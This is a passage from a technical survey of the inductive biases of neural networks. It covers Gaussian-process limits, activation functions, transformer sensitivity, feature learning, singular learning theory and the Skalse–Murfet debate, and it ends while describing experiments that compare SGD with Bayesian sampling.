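As the number of channels (units at each position) goes to infinity, a convolutional network without pooling has exactly the same Gaussian process as its function prior with and without weight sharing, as Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) found in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*. The last layer gives each position its own independent weights, so correlations between different positions cancel out of the output's covariance. Pooling adds the positions together before that layer and keeps those correlations. Novak and colleagues contrast the result without pooling with finite convolutional networks trained by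 SGD, which do benefit from treating shifted images alike.

Locality can also be enough without weight sharing when the relevant pattern is always in the same place. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) studies labels that depend on a short run of neighbouring bits. Locally connected networks, which apply separate weights to each window of the input, learn these labels as well as convolutional networks do.

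Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, separate the two effects by training convolutional and locally connected networks with SGD on a stream of fresh examples. The target is itself a convolutional network with P positions. If the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated, both networks follow the same learning curve, but the convolutional network learns exactly P times faster. With 100 positions, it needs 1,000 examples where the locally connected network needs 100,000. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to D, the number of features in each window, if the window is the same size as the target's, and in proportion to D log D if it is larger.

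Positions in natural images are correlated, which can shrink the advantage of weight sharing. In the same model, the convolutional network's final error rises with the correlation. The locally connected network's final error does not change, and it is lower than the convolutional network's when both use the same learning rate. If each network uses the best learning rate for the length of its training run, the locally connected network does better in short runs and the convolutional network does better in long runs. These results include the effects of SGD, so they do not measure the function prior alone.

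Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, reach a compatible conclusion by bounding the number of examples needed. Locality improves the bounds but limits which functions the network can express. Some weight-sharing schemes that lack convolution's shift symmetry give similar bounds, so the bounds do not show an advantage specific to convolution. The bounds depend on the size of the filters' weights and, for a large class of activation functions, do not depend on the dimension of the input.

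### Activation functions and normalisation

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared architectures by drawing random weights and measuring the resulting functions. They evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs, split the output into waves of different frequencies, and treated a higher average frequency as higher complexity. Measures based on polynomials and on compression gave closely correlated results.

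Random ReLU networks almost always computed low-frequency functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, the complexity of the functions rose steeply with depth and weight size. Width did not affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at every depth because signals can bypass the activation functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread, made complexity independent of weight size.

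Gating, in which the network multiplies signals together, raised complexity even with ReLUs. Multiplying two waves produces a faster one. For example, the product of waves with frequencies 3 and 4 contains a wave of frequency 7. Attention layers in transformers also multiply signals, so a transformer combines components that raise complexity with others that lower it.

Teney and colleagues also built a network whose parameters directly set the strength of each frequency, with no preference among them. With random parameters, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless, as one would expect from a prior with nearly equal eigenvalues.

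To test whether the preference matters after training, the researchers used lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. Each list's label depended on the remainder when its sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4, and the label changes more often when the divisor is smaller. ReLU networks could fit all the training sets but generalised only for the divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three tasks once the researchers multiplied the signals before each activation by a suitable constant, and the best constant was larger for targets that changed more rapidly. Some activation functions failed even with a tuned constant, so matching the target's complexity is not enough.

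Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, automatically searched for better activation functions. They defined the activation function as a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a freshly initialised network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. They repeated this with new initial weights and data splits, which favoured curves that work across training runs.

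For image classification, a search that started from a ReLU ended near the GELU, a smooth variant already in common use, and improved accuracy only slightly. When the network instead had to output the class of the same images as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, the learned activations were clearly better and produced more complex functions. This suggests that the suitable prior depends on the form of the output as well as the subject of the data.

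On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Across 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, networks using a single activation function learned from all the tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU networks. In another test, each image joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half was enough to predict the training labels. ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks with another activation function relied more on the photograph, though long training still moved them back towards the digit.

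These experiments used small fully connected networks, and the search adapted each activation to the task's data. The results show that better priors exist for some tasks, but not that anyone could have chosen them in advance. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) continues this approach, again keeping the learned activation fixed during training so that it changes the inductive bias instead of helping the network fit the training data.

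*Deep lifts* (2026) derives guarantees from the architecture alone. It considers deep ReLU networks drawn uniformly from all parameter settings that fit the training data. This distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior for a uniform parameter prior and noiseless labels, so the guarantees do not depend on any bias of SGD towards particular solutions.

### Transformers and single-input changes

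Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are strongly biased toward functions whose output rarely changes when one input changes. A function's sensitivity at a string of bits is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared random transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time. With weights drawn from a uniform distribution, the transformers' functions were far less sensitive than the LSTMs'. With the weight distributions used in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

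Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a stronger result for long inputs. They considered transformers with L layers and D numbers at each position, and drew the weights uniformly from a bounded region. With probability 1, for every sufficiently large length N, at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings have sensitivity zero, meaning that no single flip changes the output. If a function has fewer such strings at every length, its prior probability is zero.

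| Function of N bits | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity zero | Has the theorem ruled it out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | N | None | Yes |
| Value of the first bit | 1 | None | Yes |
| Whether most bits are 1 | About √N | Nearly all 2ᴺ | No |

Judged by average sensitivity, the first-bit function should be the easiest of the three. It is also the easiest for fully connected networks, where functions of one bit have the largest eigenvalues after the constant function. These networks have a separate weight for each input, so one input can easily have a large effect. A transformer's attention instead averages over positions, so the effect of one bit on the final output usually shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. Layer normalisation can magnify a small effect by dividing by a small spread, but Kövér and colleagues show that this happens only in a small part of the parameter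 space.

A Boolean function drawn uniformly at random has at least one insensitive string with a probability of about 63% for long inputs, compared with 100% for a random transformer. The number of Boolean functions with insensitive strings therefore does not fully explain the result.

The theorem requires the output to clear the decision threshold by a fixed margin, and it holds only for sufficiently large N, which can mean very long inputs. For 12 layers and D = 768, the number of insensitive strings it guarantees exceeds the total number of strings until N reaches about 208, so it cannot apply to shorter inputs. In the experiments, trained transformers did learn the first-bit function at moderate lengths. They also learned majority reliably but failed on parity.

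A strong simplicity bias can help when the labels are unreliable. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with fully connected networks on noisy data built from parities of k bits. It finds that the transformers' stronger simplicity bias makes them less prone to overfitting and better at learning from this data.

### Feature learning

The Gaussian-process calculation leaves out feature learning, in which a finite network can change its hidden units to represent patterns that matter for the task. The kernel in this calculation depends on the architecture and the parameter prior but not on the labels, so its modes and their eigenvalues stay fixed during learning. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) explains that feature learning disappears in the standard infinite-width limit, where Bayesian inference reduces to regression with a predetermined kernel.

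A fixed kernel can need far more examples than a Bayesian machine that learns which inputs matter. Suppose there are 100 switches with values −1 and 1, and the label is the product of two of them. There are 4,950 possible pairs, and a fully connected kernel gives their products the same eigenvalue. By the conservation law, it can learn at most about 10% of each product from 500 examples, so its mean squared error is at least about 0.81. A Bayesian machine with a prior spread evenly over the 4,950 products has a total log loss of at most log₂ 4,950, or about 12 bits. Once a few dozen examples have identified the pair, it can ignore the other 98 switches, which the fixed kernel cannot do.

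Feature learning does not always help this much. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found no clear advantage for trained fully connected networks over Gaussian processes with fixed kernels.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how recent Bayesian theories often start from the Gaussian process, which is solvable, and then add the effects of finite width. Many of them study the proportional limit, in which the width and the number of examples grow together. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports that, in work from 2024, multiplying the infinite-width kernel by a single number was enough to closely match experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

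Multiplying the kernel by a single number is a weak form of feature learning. Doubling the kernel changes the average prediction exactly as halving the ridge penalty would, and doesn't change it if there is no penalty. This rescaling cannot pick out the relevant pair among the 100 switches, because all the pairs keep equal eigenvalues. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) similarly describes networks in the proportional limit as equivalent to kernel methods with the best possible regularisation.

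*A simple mean field model of feature learning* cites a 2025 result by Aiudi and colleagues that a single number describes how the kernel changes in a fully connected network, while in a convolutional network the kernel changes differently at different positions. A convolutional network can therefore give more weight to informative parts of an image, which its infinite-width limit cannot do.

There are several ways to obtain stronger feature learning:

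- **More data.** *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* studies networks with one hidden layer and about as many examples as parameters. If the input size and the width both double, the number of examples quadruples. The data can then change the features substantially.
- **Smaller initial outputs.** *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a "rich" limit, in which the prior makes the output shrink as the network widens. With 10,000 hidden units and outgoing weights of typical size 1/10,000 instead of 1/100, the random contributions add up to about 0.01 instead of 1. To fit labels of 1, the hidden units must change so that their contributions reinforce one another. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) uses such scaling to treat recurrent and feedforward networks together.
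- **Rare functions.** *Beyond NNGP* uses large-deviation theory, which calculates how quickly the probability of an unusual outcome falls as a system grows. Data can concentrate the posterior on functions that were very improbable under the prior, and the features then adapt even at infinite width. In its numerical tests, the theory accurately predicted the behaviour of finite networks.

*Lecture notes* (2026) treats the two main Bayesian approaches, rescaling the kernel and adapting its structure to the data, in a single framework. There is still no general calculation for realistic networks. According to *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, theorists understand Bayesian networks well if they leave out nonlinear activation functions, depth or finite width. The paper's theory includes all three, but only approximately.

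## What singular learning theory says about the bias, and what it leaves open

Random sampling and kernel calculations describe the function prior of one architecture at a time, whereas Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers a very wide class of Bayesian machines. It describes how quickly the prior mass near a target shrinks as "near" is defined more strictly. This rate determines how a machine's predictions improve once it has plenty of data. Researchers disagree about whether the theory also explains why neural networks generalise.

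### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if no two parameter settings give the same predictions and every small change to the parameters changes the predictions in proportion. A model that fails either condition is singular. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) state the second condition as a requirement that the Fisher information matrix be invertible everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters.

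Neural networks fail both conditions. Swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions, and if a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights have no effect. The straight-line machine with slope θ₁ and intercept θ₂θ₃ is also singular. In the plane of θ₂ and θ₃, the intercept is zero on two crossing lines, and at the crossing, changing either factor alone does not change the function. Classical approximations to the marginal likelihood do not apply to such machines because they assume that the loss curves upward in every direction around the best setting.

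### How fast the mass near the target shrinks

Let K(θ) be the expected loss of the setting θ minus the expected loss of the best setting, now measured in nats. As before, V(ε) is the prior mass of the settings within ε of the best, so that K(θ) ≤ ε. If K is analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where the logarithm is natural and c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The proof relies on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964, which makes it possible to change coordinates until K looks like a product of powers of the parameters.

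The table shows some simple cases with two parameters, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

| K(θ) | λ | m | V(0.01) | V(0.0001) | V(0.000001) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ₁² + θ₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.0079 | 0.000079 | 0.00000079 |
| θ₁² (θ₂ has no effect) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| θ₁²θ₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.0079 |
| θ₁⁴ (θ₂ has no effect) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |

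The first row behaves like a regular model. A bowl-shaped loss confines each of d parameters to a range proportional to √ε, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ is d/2. This is why people often read 2λ as an effective number of parameters. Murfet and Troiani (2025) point out in *Programs as Singularities* that, with a smooth, positive prior, singular models have a λ of at most d/2. In the third row, the mass shrinks with the same power of ε as in the second, but is larger by a factor that grows with log 1/ε.

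Two rules are enough to calculate λ and m for the examples below. The first applies when K(θ) is a product of powers of the parameters. The integral of K(θ)^z over the prior becomes infinite at certain negative values of z. The largest of these is −λ, and m is the order of the pole there. For K(θ) = θ₁²θ₂² and a uniform prior, the integral is 1/(2z + 1)², which has a pole of order 2 at −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. In general, λ is 1 divided by the largest exponent, and m is the number of parameters with that exponent.

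The other rule applies when K is a sum of terms that share no parameters. The integral of e^(−nK) over the prior is then a product of one integral per term. Each of these shrinks like n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) as n grows, with its own λ and m, so multiplying them adds the values of λ and the values of m − 1.

### Free energy and prediction error

The free energy F is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is also the machine's total log loss on the training data. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state Watanabe's formula for n examples as

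F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term

where L is the average loss of the best setting on those examples. The mixture bound already gives half of this result. With a tolerance of 1/n, it limits the machine's expected excess loss to 1 + log 1/V(1/n), which equals λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. Watanabe's formula adds that the machine does no better than this, apart from the constant. For the lamp with an unknown probability of lighting, λ is 1/2, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds ½ log 100 = 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. The bound calculated earlier for that lamp rose by the same amount.

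The formula requires independent examples from a single distribution, an analytic loss and a bounded region of parameters. It also requires the log-likelihood ratio between a parameter setting and the best one to vary little when K is small, which holds if the machine can represent the true distribution.

The expected loss on the next example is the expected free energy of n + 1 examples minus that of n examples. Since log(n + 1) − log n is about 1/n, a machine that can represent the truth has an expected excess loss of about λ/n. Watanabe proved this result. With 30 parameters and 1,000 examples, a regular model has an expected excess loss of about 0.015 nats per example, while a singular model with λ = 2 has about 0.002.

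### Where the map, the target and the prior enter

The parameter-function map and the target both affect λ through K, which compares the function that θ produces with the target over the distribution of inputs. For example, a network with one hidden unit and no offsets computes f(x) = θ₂ tanh(θ₁x). If the target is a function of this form with non-zero weights, the model is regular near the solution and λ is 1. If the target is the zero function, K is roughly proportional to θ₁²θ₂², so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. The machine's excess loss is therefore about half as large when the target doesn't need the hidden unit.

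The prior usually has less influence. If its density stays between two positive numbers near the best settings, replacing it with a uniform density changes V(ε) by at most a constant factor. This affects c and the bounded term in the free energy, but not λ or m.

A prior density that falls to zero or becomes infinite at the solution can change λ. If K is θ² and the prior density is |θ| on the range from −1 to 1, then V(ε) = ε and λ is 1, whereas a uniform prior gives 1/2. This dependence on the prior density also keeps λ the same when the coordinates change. With ψ = θ^(1/3) as the parameter, K becomes ψ⁶, and a uniform prior on ψ would give λ = 1/6. But the uniform prior on θ has a density proportional to ψ² in the new coordinate, so λ is still 1/2.

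The constant term can still matter a great deal. The two priors compared earlier for polynomials of degree 15, one with equal variances and one with shrinking variances, are both positive and finite everywhere. The model has 16 coefficients and is regular, so λ is 8 under both priors, and the leading terms of Watanabe's formula do not distinguish them. Yet their average predictions after a single example differed widely.

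The constant can also still matter at realistic sample sizes. Under a standard normal prior, the density at θ = 5 is e^(−12.5) times the density at 0. Suppose solutions at these two points fit equally well and otherwise differ only in λ, which is lower by 1/2 at θ = 5. The lower λ makes up for the lower prior density only after e²⁵, or about 72 billion, examples.

### Skalse's objection and his polynomial

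In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse claims that singular learning theory "abstracts away from both" the parameter prior and the parameter-function map. Since these determine the inductive bias, he concludes that the theory cannot explain generalisation. He argues that Watanabe's theorem about prediction error does not help explain it unless the machine's implicit prior also suits the problems people expect to face. The theory's supporters had linked a low λ to simple functions, and simple functions to good generalisation. Skalse denies that the link between low λ and simplicity is mathematically necessary.

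His counterexample is a machine with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

If the only training example is the point (1, 1), the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and f(x) = 1 seems the most natural guess. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave that function unchanged. The machine would then prefer the most complicated of the five, even though the machine satisfies all the theory's assumptions.

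Skalse does not calculate λ. In the comments on his article, the mathematician Daniel Murfet said of an earlier version that he was not sure which solution had the lower λ. The calculation below is new, so no published source supports it, but it needs only the two rules above.

If every input is x = 1, K depends only on f(1). The settings that fit satisfy θ₁ = 1 minus the sum of the other four coefficients, and they form a smooth surface with no crossings. Every solution on it has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, whichever of the five functions it computes. A learning coefficient defined by that one input therefore favours none of the five functions.

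To compare the five functions as separate targets, the inputs must include at least five different values of x. With normal noise on the outputs, K is then close to zero only if all five coefficients are close to the target's, and it behaves like the sum of their squared errors. Since no two coefficients share a parameter, each one contributes separately:

- If the target's coefficient is zero and the machine writes it as a product of k parameters, the squared error is the product of their squares. This contributes 1/2 to λ and k − 1 to m − 1.
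- If the target's coefficient is 1, the solutions form a smooth surface. This contributes 1/2 to λ and nothing to m − 1.

Every target therefore has λ = 5/2. For x⁴, the four zero coefficients are products of two, three, four and five parameters, so m − 1 is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. For the constant function, the zero coefficients are products of one, two, three and four parameters, so m − 1 is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

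As a check, we can calculate the prior masses exactly if each parameter is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. The last three columns give the mass of the settings whose coefficients are all within the stated tolerance of the target's, relative to the mass near the constant function.

| Target | λ | m | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 17 | 51 | 122 |
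| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 5.0 | 10 | 18 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Skalse is right that the machine favours x⁴, but the reason is the multiplicity, not a lower learning coefficient λ. At a typical solution, x⁴ and the constant function both leave ten directions in which the parameters can move without changing the function. For x⁴, the sheets of parameter settings that give the same function cross in more places, which adds powers of log 1/ε to the mass. The preference for x⁴ over the constant therefore grows slowly, by a factor of about seven between the first tolerance and the last. A difference of 1/2 in λ would have multiplied it by 100.

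A small change to the example restores Skalse's original claim. Suppose the machine computes the straight line f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂³. For the target x, the slope contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ and the intercept contributes 1/6, because its squared error is θ₂⁶. For the target 1, each contributes 1/2. So λ is 2/3 for the sloping line and 1 for the constant. Cubing the slope parameter instead of the intercept parameter swaps these values. Skalse's conclusion therefore still holds, and a low λ does not always go with a function that people would call simple.

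### Crossings that do not dominate

Skalse also questions the claim that the posterior eventually concentrates where valleys of low loss cross. If it did, studying a few such points might reveal how a network can generalise. He considers the loss min(|x|, |y|), whose valleys lie along the two axes and cross at the origin. A random walk through the region of low loss would spend little time near the crossing.

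The analytic loss x²y² has the same valleys as min(|x|, |y|), and they cross at the origin. Let x and y be uniform between −1 and 1, and consider the square where both are within 0.1 of zero. For min(|x|, |y|), this square contains about 10% of the low-loss mass, however small the tolerance. For x²y², it contains 42% at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and 69% at 10⁻¹², and its share approaches 100% very slowly as the tolerance shrinks further.

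This matters for networks with ReLUs, whose loss is not analytic in the parameters. Skalse does not think this alone is a serious problem, because an analytic activation function can approximate a ReLU. But the theorems apply in the limit of infinite data, where an approximation that is good for a realistic amount of data may behave differently from the original.

### What the replies settled

Murfet's reply to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* separated two puzzles. The first is how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalise at all, when the usual Bayesian information criterion penalises a model by (d/2) log n for d parameters and n examples. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about.

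Murfet thinks the theory comes close to solving the first puzzle, because the complexity penalty is λ log n rather than (d/2) log n, and λ can be far below d/2. Some doubt remains about whether real datasets are large enough for the formula to apply and whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning. Skalse never found the puzzle very mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some prior probability to every computable model.

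They agreed that the theory does not solve the second puzzle. Murfet listed the work on neural networks at the time: learning coefficients for tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and a forthcoming result by Miki Aoyagi on deep linear networks, whose λ stays bounded as depth increases. None of this explains what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural".

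Murfet does think that the theory makes the second puzzle more precise. For a single parameter setting drawn from the posterior, the expected error is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a further quantity from Watanabe's theory. Explaining why networks generalise then means explaining why L₀, λ and ν are low for natural data. Skalse accepted that this is a real reduction of the problem, but expects faster progress from studying the parameter-function map directly.

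Foré objected to the claim that the theory abstracts from the prior and the map, since λ depends on both and on the target. The polynomial illustrates this, because its bias towards x⁴ comes entirely from how the map combines the parameters. Skalse's premise is therefore too strong as stated. More accurately, the theorems take the prior and the map as given, and hold whether or not these suit the target. Finding out whether a particular network has a low λ for a particular task requires calculating or estimating it.

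Murfet also disputed that the learning coefficient λ should match ordinary notions of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a function, whereas λ measures the information needed to refine a parameter setting that is already nearly right. If m is 1, halving the remaining error takes λ bits. One can build a machine for which refining a constant function takes more information than refining a curve, and Murfet sees no contradiction in that. He added that the formula does not mean that solutions are favoured because they occupy large regions of parameter space, since a region's total prior mass affects only the constant term.

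Jesse Hoogland thought the polynomial was pathological because its symmetries are the same everywhere. Multiplying θ₂ by a nonzero number and dividing θ₃ by it leaves the function unchanged at every parameter setting. Neural networks also have symmetries that exist only for some functions. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes a chain of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can slide along the line until it reaches the next joint, without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of these local symmetries, so Hoogland expected λ to track simplicity much better in networks than in the polynomial.

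His description of the polynomial is not quite right, since its degeneracy also varies from place to place. Where a product of parameters is zero, the smooth surface of solutions turns into crossing sheets, which is why the five targets have different multiplicities. But his expectation about neural networks is plausible, and the network with one tanh unit is a small example of it. Another commenter pointed out that spare units in a wide network also lower λ, because they create extra freedom around the solution. Skalse agreed that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he still objects that this is a fact about their parameter-function maps that the general theorems do not establish.

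By the end, Skalse thought he and Murfet agreed on the technical claims. Murfet conceded that some popular introductions had led readers to think the theory explained why neural networks generalise. Both expected it to be more useful for understanding sudden changes during training. Murfet considers it an empirical question whether the large-data formulas are relevant, and reported that the free-energy formula had worked surprisingly well in a small model with fairly little data.

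### Programs with the same output and different λ

Murfet and Troiani later used Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, to study what λ measures, if not the simplicity of a function. A universal machine runs a program by repeatedly reading its code from a tape. In their model, each reading may return a wrong entry, and the probabilities of these errors are the parameters. An ordinary program is a setting in which all the error probabilities are zero. Since the probabilities can vary continuously, every correct program has a local learning coefficient, which is λ calculated from the settings close to that program.

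Two programs that give the same answers have equal training loss on any dataset, but they can have different local learning coefficients. The posterior mass in a small neighbourhood of the program with the lower coefficient then grows relative to the mass around the other, roughly in proportion to n raised to the difference in coefficients, where n is the number of training examples. If the coefficients differ by 1, a thousand times more data shifts the odds towards the program with the lower coefficient by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring logarithms.

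This is consistent with the earlier result that data never change the odds between settings that compute the same function, because the neighbourhoods also contain settings whose outputs are slightly wrong. As data accumulate, they rule out more of these settings around the program that is more sensitive to errors. The preference between the two programs therefore comes from how the functions near them behave.

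Error correction gives the clearest link between a program's structure and its coefficient. Suppose any single misreading of the code can change the output. If the probability of a misreading is θ, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to θ, and the excess loss is proportional to θ². If the program can recover from any single misreading, a wrong answer takes at least two, so its probability is at most proportional to θ² and the excess loss to θ⁴. In general, if d kinds of error are possible and the program corrects every combination of up to C errors, then

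λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

With C = 0, this is the usual bound of d/2. The bound holds only if the program is protected from every kind of error other than the d it can correct. Some such protection is essential in this model because the machine has no time to correct an error in the last step, when it writes its answer. Adding error-correcting code to a program may also introduce new places for errors, so it does not necessarily lower λ for the full set of errors.

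Murfet and Troiani analysed a small program that reads a string of As and Bs and accepts it if it contains an A. Its code has 30 possible kinds of single error. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. For 24 of the kinds, no single misreading changed any answer. If only these 24 errors can occur, the bound on λ is 6 instead of 12. Two combinations of the remaining errors also cancel to second order, which leaves only four directions in which the loss increases quadratically. One of the most sensitive parts of the code is the instruction that keeps the machine in its accepting state after it finds an A.

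The loss also reflects how a program branches. If one part of the code handles some inputs and another part handles the rest, errors in the two parts never affect the same input, so to second order their effects on the loss add.

All of this depends on how the universal machine runs the code. Murfet and Troiani describe a machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of executing it, so the structure of the skipped code has no effect on the loss. They do not claim that λ is a property of a program independent of the machine, and they say that most other ways of making programs continuous would show no precise link between λ and program structure. Their results support Murfet's view that λ measures how much it takes to refine a solution within a given machine, but do not show that trained neural networks contain programs of this kind.

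### Learning coefficients and compression

Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to the length of a code. A sender describes a function from the model, then sends the data encoded with that function's predictions. The description cannot specify real-valued parameters exactly, so the sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of functions. They give each function on the grid a code of length log(1/V), where V is the share of parameter space that produces nearly the same predictions as that function.

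A finer grid improves the predictions but makes the description longer. With n examples, the best spacing is about 1/n in excess loss, because the data do not justify finer distinctions. If the true distribution belongs to the model, the message is longer than an ideal code for the data by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term

This is the excess in Watanabe's formula again.

An experiment tested this connection on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many stages of training. It compared an estimate of each model's local learning coefficient with how far the model could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates tended to be harder to compress. When the models were compressed by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over a large part of training.

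The comparison is useful as an indirect check on the estimates, because nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. It is weaker evidence about inductive bias. Both quantities change during training, so some of the correlation could come from that shared trend. Compressibility also does not show which functions the network favoured before training. In addition, the theorem assumes independent examples and a true distribution inside the model, and internet text fits neither assumption well.

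Troiani and Murfet went on to compare λ with program length in Solomonoff induction. They showed that for data from a suitable Bayesian model, the Solomonoff mixture M satisfies

−log M(data) ≤ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term

The proof constructs a single program that imitates the Bayesian machine for every n. The program divides parameter space into small cubes and uses random bits to choose one according to the prior. It generates outputs from the parameter setting at the centre of the cube, and when it needs more precision, it chooses a smaller cube inside the current one. At step t, the remaining imprecision changes the log-probability of the output by at most 1/t². These errors sum to at most π²/6 over the whole sequence, so the probability the program gives any dataset is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian machine's. The constant term also covers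 the length of the program, including its description of the model and the prior.

The result is only an upper bound, and it can be loose. If a short program can compute the true distribution exactly, then by the mixture bound M loses at most a fixed number of bits to that distribution, with no log n term. For example, a regular model with five parameters has λ = 5/2, so the λ log n term is about 50 bits after a million examples. If the true parameter values are simple fractions that take 20 bits to write down, the program that states them outright gives a better bound than the program that refines them gradually. The reverse holds if the values have no short description.

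## Whether networks trained by gradient descent follow the Bayesian prediction

Practitioners usually train networks with SGD instead of sampling them from the posterior. Let P_B(f | D) be the posterior probability of a function f given training data D, and let P_SGD(f | D) be the probability that SGD, started from random weights, ends at f. If the two are close, the prior and the parameter-function map also explain how SGD-trained networks generalise; otherwise, the optimiser has an inductive bias of its own.

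The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a common belief that gradient-based training itself tends to find solutions that generalise, even without a penalty term in the loss.

### Gradient descent on two weights

The perceptron with two switches and no offset shows that either answer is possible. Suppose its weights start as independent standard normal numbers, and the only training example is that input 10 has label 1. The second switch is off in this example, so gradient descent never changes w₂. It changes only w₁, and the final value depends on the loss and on when training stops:

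- If training stops as soon as the label is right, and the steps are tiny, a positive w₁ stays where it started and a negative w₁ ends just above zero.
- The logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, keeps falling as the output grows, so w₁ increases without limit if training never stops.
- Squared error with a target output of 1 takes w₁ to exactly 1.

| Method | OR | x₁ | x₁ and not x₂ | Probability of label 1 at input 11 |
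| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian, given the label | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Gradient descent, stopped at once | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Gradient descent, logistic loss, never stopped | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gradient descent, squared error | 50% | 34% | 16% | 84% |

The two versions that use only the label differ from the Bayesian result in opposite directions. A theorem that Soudry and colleagues published in 2018 covers endless training with the logistic loss. If a linear classifier can separate the two classes, gradient descent on this loss approaches the separating boundary farthest from the nearest examples. The preference for that boundary comes from the optimiser, not from the prior.

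The last row is an exact Bayesian posterior, but for a different likelihood. If the machine learns that the output equals 1, rather than only that it is positive, the posterior fixes w₁ at 1 and leaves w₂ with its prior distribution. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 proof by Matthews and colleagues that gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights gives exact posterior samples for linear regression models in general. No such proof covers ordinary deep networks, so researchers have to measure how close the distribution produced by gradient descent is to the Bayesian posterior.

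### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard and colleagues estimated both probabilities for several standard architectures. They turned each dataset into a two-class problem, such as telling even digits from odd ones, and identified each function by its labels on a test set of 50 or 100 inputs. To estimate P_SGD, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting weights, stopped each after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each labelling of the test set occurred. To estimate P_B, they used the Gaussian process that describes the same architecture at infinite width.

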